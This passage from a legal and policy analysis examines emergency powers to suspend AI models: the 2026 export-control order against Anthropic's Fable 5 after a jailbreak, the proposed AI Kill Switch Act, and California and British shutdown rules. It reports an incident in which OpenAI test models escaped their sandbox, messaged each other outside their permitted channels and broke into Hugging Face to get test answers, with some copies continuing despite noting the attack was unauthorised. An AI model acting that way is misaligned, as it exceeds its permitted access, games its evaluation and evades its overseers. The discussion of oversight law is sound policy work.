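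The survey and its critics disagree less about emergency suspensions than they appear to, because the survey mainly covers tracking and licensing. A law that lets the government collect test results or ration chips may help it supervise AI without giving anyone the power to switch off a model. After *Learning Resources*, the critics' narrower readings are the safer guide to what a court would accept.

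The government can take a model offline for a while on a weak legal argument, just as Roosevelt relied on one to keep the banks closed until Congress ratified his order. A company may comply first and argue afterwards, especially if it faces heavy penalties or depends on government contracts. In practice, how far the government can stretch these laws may therefore depend on whether the developer is willing to sue.

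Ball and Frazier suggest instead using existing powers to help potential targets defend themselves. Developers would voluntarily let the government test a new model two or three weeks before release. If the tests showed that a serious cyber incident was imminent, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could use a federal response fund to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their security weaknesses. This plan requires no new law or strained reading of an existing one, but it depends on developers' cooperation and would not stop a model already causing harm.

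## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export-control law governs what American companies may send abroad, so it is an odd tool for switching off an online service. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used it for that purpose less than a day after officials first heard of a problem with Fable 5.

### From release to suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released both models, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, had filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had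 objected. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that its researchers had found. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but offering no details. Anthropic kept them running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

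Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington the following Monday, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not order Anthropic to turn anything off. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered a student in Texas on a temporary visa.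 It probably also covered an American logging in from Paris, because it applied to every destination.

The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a way to sort its users. Even a passport check would have been too crude, because it would have shut out permanent residents. Many requests also reach a model through another company's software, so Anthropic would often have seen only that company's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could cover a customer's foreign employees who used the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents.

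Officials seem to have wanted the worldwide withdrawal, which Anthropic presented as a side effect of the order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that evening that the company could no longer keep the model available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to the account quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. This fits the sequence of events, since officials first asked for a withdrawal and turned to export law when they didn't get one.

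Lutnick's purpose matters legally because export law gives his department no general power over what Americans use at home. If he meant to end Americans' access too, a challenger could rely on *Little v. Barreme*, the 1804 ship case. The government would answer that the letter did not restrict Americans in the United States and that Anthropic chose how to comply.

The shutdown also hurt the government, including the National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include researchers needed to fix the fault, as Rozenshtein pointed out.

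### The legal machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technical information for national security reasons. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which also cover some disclosures inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, this counts as an export to India, called a deemed export.

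A licence requirement usually comes from a published rule. BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, effective immediately. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not need their formal approval for these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

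Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that neither of the two authorities Lutnick cited easily fits his order. One is a regulation on exports to military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that he feared such users might obtain the models, but he did not identify the military-intelligence uses he had in mind, and his order covered the whole world.

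The other authority is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process they believe the section requires. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary.

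Congress also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. With narrow exceptions, the department does not have to propose a rule and take comments before acting. A company cannot bring the usual court challenge that an agency acted arbitrarily, but it can still argue that officials went beyond what the statute allows.

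Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5, filed a lawsuit in Washington on 23 June. It claimed that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

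It is hard to say what Anthropic has exported when someone in Berlin types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer. If the regulations cover nothing in that exchange, the department had no basis for cutting off almost any of the users it did.

The model's weights are the easiest part to call an export because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly restrict Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the file. It could also cover a copy that a cloud company ran in an overseas data centre, since that file would have crossed a border. Neither case would justify stopping service from American servers. The government's standing list of controlled items doesn't justify it either. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added some model weights to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

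The models' answers are a stronger candidate for a controlled export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably includes a model's instructions for a cyberattack. Sending those instructions to Berlin would then be an export. But this theory supports banning only dangerous answers, and most answers are harmless. To ban them all, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The letter did not rely on this theory. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it named the models, not their outputs, and did not specify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build.

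The last and broadest theory is that letting a foreigner use the model "releases" its technology. The essay calls this a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

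The department's best reply is that a model can be copied through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on huge numbers of answers from someone else's. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the treatment of object code suggests that use does not count as a release just because it could allow slow, imperfect copying. Distillation also takes many questions, so it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for refusing a single user.

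Loveless sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If a jailbreak might give foreigners a cyber capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable account of the purpose of export law, but it doesn't show that the law's text covers a hosted model. After the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs, the government would be unwise to rely on purpose alone.

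Congress had considered the gap five months earlier. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the department control "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill as still before a Senate committee.

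The vote is weaker evidence against the department than it seems. One house cannot change the law by itself, and a bill's sponsor has an incentive to say that current law has a gap. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves room for an implied power. The members were also thinking mostly of Chinese companies renting American chips, and hardly at all of people using chatbots. The bureau's 2016 statement is probably more damaging, because the department would have to explain why it had changed its position.

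If the *Remote Access Security Act* had been law in June, the order would have had a much firmer basis. The text the House passed applies to any foreign person, although one supporter described it as aimed at users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. But it would give the department no power over American users, and Anthropic would still have been unable to tell them apart from foreign users.

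### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how much that mattered.

Giving the administration's account, former White House AI czar David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic patched the flaw. An official told Axios that no other company's model posed the same threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger lay in the model behind the filters. If the jailbreak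 gave access to Mythos's full abilities, any Fable 5 subscriber might have been able to use them.

Anthropic responded by giving the same tasks to other models. It found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders ask and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

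The comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what else the method might have enabled, because weaker models could find the flaws in the report anyway. thezvi proposes a better test, which is to take unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't, and see whether the jailbreak helps Fable 5 exploit it. If Fable 5 did no better than the weaker models, there would be little evidence left to support the government's fear.

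Even so, the public evidence favours Anthropic. It named the models it had tested and described what they did, whereas Kessler told the House committee only that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been quick, since less than 24 hours passed between Amazon's call and the letter. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that it had treated as an emergency.

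The jailbreak may not have been officials' only concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company. But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats a Chinese connection to the order as unconfirmed.

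Anthropic's refusal on Friday afternoon to take down Fable 5 is harder to defend than its technical case. thezvi thinks the jailbreak claim was nonsense but still believes the company should have complied and argued afterwards. A pause of a few days on its own terms might have harmed the company much less than the 18-day pause it got. But Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond and, by its own account, no details of the threat, and complying would have shown officials that they could get a model taken down with a phone call.

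### The terms of return

Access came back in two stages. The letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the institutions on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes some sense if the government was worried about who had access, since Anthropic could identify every Mythos customer but not every member of the public who used Fable.

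To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks requests that look dangerous. The classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The new filter also produces more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and the new filter widened that margin. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, programmers now face extra refusals so that Fable 5 will decline work that other models will do.

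In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

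Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. Before broadly releasing a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes independently, and set aside computing power for government research.

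Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first of these. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, though officials may want a say in a scale written by the companies it would apply to.

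The government has published nothing comparable, nor any equivalent of the list of repairs required before the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards", and Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns. The four House members had asked Lutnick for the criteria for restoring access. Without those criteria, other developers can learn from the episode that officials will act, but not what would satisfy them.

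### The request to OpenAI

The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. On 26 June, the day of the partial approval for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models and said the government had asked it to limit them at first to a small group of partners. About 20 government-approved organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had raised concerns, and the administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

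OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. OpenAI went along with it because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. The delay did less damage than the order to Anthropic did, since nobody had yet built a business on GPT‑5.6.

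Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but a company that needs official approval for each customer is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. It has less to challenge, because the government cites no statute when it makes a request, and OpenAI could have refused. But OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. One person familiar with that letter had told Axios that it created a "de-facto licensing regime", since companies would not want to antagonise the White House.

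Kessler came close to agreeing in July, when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

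## Shutdown powers proposed in Congress and California

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complained that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In November, California's governor published recommendations for a similar state power that, unlike the federal one, would let officials act before an incident.

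### Which companies and models the federal bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, a developer could use more of it before reaching the threshold.

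The bill covers only companies that operate such a system, or a product built on one, and offer the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

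The revenue condition is ambiguous because it counts revenue from "such technology". If that means one particular model, the bill would never cover a new model in the year of its release. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it would have been exempt until 2027. A court would probably count revenue from all of a company's large models, since the literal reading exempts the newest ones. Even then, the bill would not cover a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and few customers. It would probably also not cover a company that publishes open weights but does not host models.

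Cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models might themselves be covered. If Amazon earned enough from the copies of those models it runs, the secretary could send an order directly to Amazon.

The secretary must update both definitions, including these thresholds, by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. In doing so, the secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the model's importance to national security and how its developer releases the weights.

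### What companies would have to be able to do

Also within 90 days, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain four technical abilities:

- stop the model from producing answers;
- cut off users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary considers risky;
- shut the model down.

The third ability would allow the narrowest response. If the "use pattern" were a known jailbreak technique, for example, a company could block it and keep serving everyone else.

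The secretary must also consider requiring a wider range of measures for when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. These range from slowing the model down or limiting its computing power to disabling a capability, suspending the model or shutting it down. They also include moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary must consider whether any of these measures would disrupt critical infrastructure, and could decide against requiring them.

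The binding rule is due after 90 days, but the agency has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a model down. Companies might therefore have to build a shutdown switch before they see the government's advice on how to build one.

### The four kinds of covered incident

The secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

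- **Interference with a shutdown.** Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down. The text does not say who must do it, so a rogue employee could trigger this as well as the model itself.
- **Serious harm.** The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
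- **Concealment.** The model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control.** The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

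Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so the words "has occurred" are less restrictive than they look. If a company catches its model hiding from a monitor, the incident has already occurred, and the secretary can act before anyone gets hurt. The fourth kind is so broad that it arguably covers a coding agent that changes a safety setting without permission just to finish a customer's job. Companies would have to report such an event within 15 days of learning of it, and if they read the text literally, they might send the department many trivial reports.

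The requirement rules out orders based on a prediction. If intelligence officers learned that a foreign government planned to use an American model against the power grid next week, the secretary would have to wait for the attack or find some other incident to rely on. Some of the bill's supporters seem to read it more broadly. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised it in the sponsors' announcement for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The term "credible risk" appears in the part of the bill about rulemaking, but not in the part about emergency orders.

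The sponsors also presented the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 episode, but it probably would not have authorised an order against that model. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, but nobody had died, no one had reported $100 million in damage, and the model had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. The government's best argument would be that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. But the bill's examples of lost control all describe a model acting against instructions or without permission, and Fable 5 was doing what its user asked. Amazon's work might also count as red-teaming, which the bill excludes.

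### What an emergency order could require

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and it could require companies to use any of the four abilities they would have to maintain.

It is unclear whether the secretary could order a rollback. The bill mentions earlier versions only in its list of measures to consider when writing rules, and the emergency power refers to a separate list of four actions. News summaries have nevertheless reported that an order could require a move to an older version. The department could defend that reading because an order "may include" the four actions and so could presumably include others. A developer would reply that Congress wrote two lists and chose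 only one for emergency orders. Even the rulemaking list covers only moving a dependent operation, such as a hospital's scheduling system, to an earlier version. It does not clearly cover replacing the model for all users.

Rolling back a system and disabling a single capability appear only in the rulemaking list. This is a strange gap, since a rollback is often the mildest measure that would work. If the sponsors want graduated orders, the emergency section should refer to both lists.

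Under this bill, a company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (recorded data about how the model ran), notify users and operators as far as it can, and confirm to the secretary that it has carried out the order. Preserving the weights protects the evidence and lets the company restore the model if the order was a mistake. It also leaves a complete copy of the dangerous model in storage, where somebody could steal it or start it again.

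The secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The department's inspectors could therefore enter a developer's data centre to check that the company had used its switch.

The secretary must also report to Congress on the determination behind the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The bill sets no deadline for this report and does not require its publication, and it exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for returning a model to service. Its safeguards are weaker in this respect than the Taft-Hartley Act's 80-day limit or the ten-day limit on trading suspensions.

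### Appeals and penalties by the clock

Suppose the secretary orders a developer to shut down a model at noon on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, noon | The order takes effect |
| Wednesday 3 March, noon | Last moment to ask the secretary to reconsider |
| Monday 8 March | The secretary's answer is due, if the company asked at the last moment; silence counts as a refusal |
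| Friday 19 March | The order has lasted as long as the June export controls did |
| Friday 30 April | Last day to petition the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |

Asking the secretary to reconsider does not pause the order. The secretary can also refuse by doing nothing, which leaves the company with no stated reasons to challenge in court. The bill does not require a company to wait for the secretary's answer before going to court, so a well-prepared developer might file on the first day. The bill also does not mention a court-ordered stay. The D.C. Circuit could presumably grant one under its ordinary powers, but in April it declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while that case was pending. The bill leaves the courts to decide whether these terms satisfy due process.

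The bill gives only the company an express right to seek review. A hospital or software firm that loses a service it depends on gets a notice but has no such right.

A company could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day for ignoring the order and up to $2 million a day for breaking other parts of the law. The secretary would first have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and weigh factors such as good faith and earlier violations, so the actual penalty might be much lower. A company would not be penalized for minor violations and technical defects that it corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

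For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $360 million is more than eight months' revenue from its models. The largest developers might find it easier to bear, since a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more than $20 million a day by leaving that model on. But the attorney general could also sue, and a company that defied a judge's order would risk being held in contempt.

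### The Hugging Face breach under the bill's definitions

The sponsors' other example was the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks, to measure the most they could do. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

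An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how copies of the model working on separate tasks left one another messages, shared what they had found and divided up the work. Some copies refused to take part, while others noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway.

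OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company. The research model is harder to classify. The bill requires a covered company to offer systems to third parties, but its only condition for a system is a minimum amount of computing power used. On that reading, a developer with large public products could also receive an order about a model it keeps to itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) instead describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would exclude the research model. OpenAI has said that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, but has not said what the computing cost.

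Two of the four kinds of incident do not fit this case. OpenAI has not reported that the models resisted an instruction to shut down. Nobody died, and the damage was probably far below $100 million. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Concealment is arguable. The models communicated through channels they were not supposed to have, but OpenAI's monitors for spotting misbehaviour were not running on these evaluations.

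Loss of control fits much better. OpenAI has described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and some copies stopped working on their own task to help the group. OpenAI could still say that the models pursued the goal it gave them, solving the test, by terrible means.

The testing exclusion probably defeats the case anyway. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the breach would fall outside the law because it arose within a deliberate evaluation. The department's best reply is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were never part of OpenAI's environment. This is a sensible argument about what the law ought to cover. But the exclusion also applies to "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which probably includes an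 evaluation even if it goes badly wrong.

The department might do better to rely on earlier events. OpenAI says models began exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet in May, during training runs. This could be a covered incident in its own right, because training a model is not obviously the same as testing it. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the behaviour in late May. If that made the company "aware" of an incident, its report would have been due in the first half of June, about a month before the break-in. OpenAI would answer that nobody yet understood what the team had seen.

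The sponsors almost certainly wrote the definitions without this case in mind. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

Some exclusion for testing is necessary. Testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things and resisting shutdown, and a company that had to report these behaviors to the government every time might test less. But the exclusion could be limited to tests that stay inside their intended environment, since a test is no longer safe if the model breaks into another company's servers, whatever the test's purpose.

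Even with that change, an emergency order would have come late. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, two days before the public learned of its involvement, and it later deactivated and encrypted the research model. An order on 21 July would mostly have required the company to finish a shutdown it had already begun. The duty to preserve the weights and the government audit would have been more useful, because outsiders would not have had to rely on OpenAI's word. Faster reporting might have helped most. Under the bill's 15-day limit, a company that discovered a break-in on 19 July could wait until 3 August to tell the government.

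### A switch left with the companies

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave AI companies in control of the shutdown switch. An attempt to pass it in the Senate failed on 16 September 2026.

This approach avoids the risk that an official will shut down a harmless model, but it depends on the company noticing a problem and agreeing that it is serious. The two cases from the summer show how either condition can fail. OpenAI missed the early signs for weeks, though it stopped its models once it understood what they were doing. Anthropic knew about the jailbreak in Fable 5 but did not think it justified withdrawing the model. Giving Anthropic its own shutdown button would have changed nothing, since it could already turn the model off. Anthropic was probably right about the danger, but another developer might refuse and be wrong.

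A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose a ban and a pause, and is not an emergency power.

### California's recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024 that included a kill switch. In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving rogue AI, he revived the kill switch idea and ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

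California's proposal would let state officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu, adds that the order would take effect immediately but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance.

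Developers would get the first chance to act. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds cases in which the company cannot contain it, and reports that a full shutdown would be a last resort. Companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access, and independent technical bodies would test those plans periodically. The Al Bayan article also notes that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable.

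California's trigger is looser than the federal one because it lets officials act on a threat, but stricter because the threatened harm must be much larger. Existing state law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. The federal bill sets the thresholds at 10 deaths or $100 million. If California legislators kept the state definition, a cyberattack expected to cost $300 million would not qualify unless officials could also show a serious risk of losing control.

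California's least-restrictive rule is more useful than the federal bill's requirement of proportionality because it makes a judge consider what else would have worked, such as a rollback or a block on one capability. Under a proportionality test, the judge compares the order with the incident, and a terrible incident can make almost any order look reasonable. In the 1959 steel strike, the Supreme Court declined to make the government consider narrower options because the statute did not require it, but California's version would.

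In the Fable 5 case, officials would have needed compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could produce the same results would have been a strong defense in court. The Hugging Face breach came closer to posing a serious risk of lost control, but OpenAI was already stopping its models, so the state would have had little reason to step in. Both outcomes seem right given what is publicly known, although California's officials would have had to judge the Fable 5 jailbreak within hours, before Anthropic had published its tests.

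The report also proposes cutting California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Al Bayan gives a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. Officials would need something like this to stop threats before they happen, because they cannot act on a danger that only the developer knows about.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these powers is law. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the newly elected members take their seats in January. If Congress doesn't pass them by then, his bill and Kennedy's will both lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu would be well placed to reintroduce his, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, have elected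 him to their fourth-ranking post.

California's recommendations are not binding until the state legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills once they return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but did not take a position on the shutdown power in its published response.

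Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing frontier AI, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those categories do not include a shutdown power, but under California's plan, officials would rely on incident reports and independent auditors to know when to use one. According to a summary that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released on 19 November, the bill would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, but its text had not yet changed to match.

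## Powers in the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and China

British users lost Fable 5 in June because of a decision in Washington that their government had no part in. A government that does not host a model's developer has fewer ways to control the model. It can give orders to the data centres and networks on its territory, and to the organisations there that use the model. The United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and China all have laws that allow some of these orders, but only Australia's laws and Britain's general emergency law are designed to work within hours or days.

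### Britain's general emergency law

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary law in an emergency. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, and disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI-driven attack on the power grid would qualify. A model hiding its abilities from its developer's monitors would be a covered incident under the American AI Kill Switch Act, but probably not an emergency under the British Act.

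Ministers must be satisfied that the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that they urgently need new rules to deal with it, and that existing law might be too slow or too weak. Unlike the American bill, the Act lets ministers act on good intelligence about a planned attack, because it covers emergencies that are about to occur.

The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if the formalities would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property. But they must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and they cannot ban strikes, impose conscription or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

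Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold. Courts can strike the regulations down, as they can other rules made by ministers.

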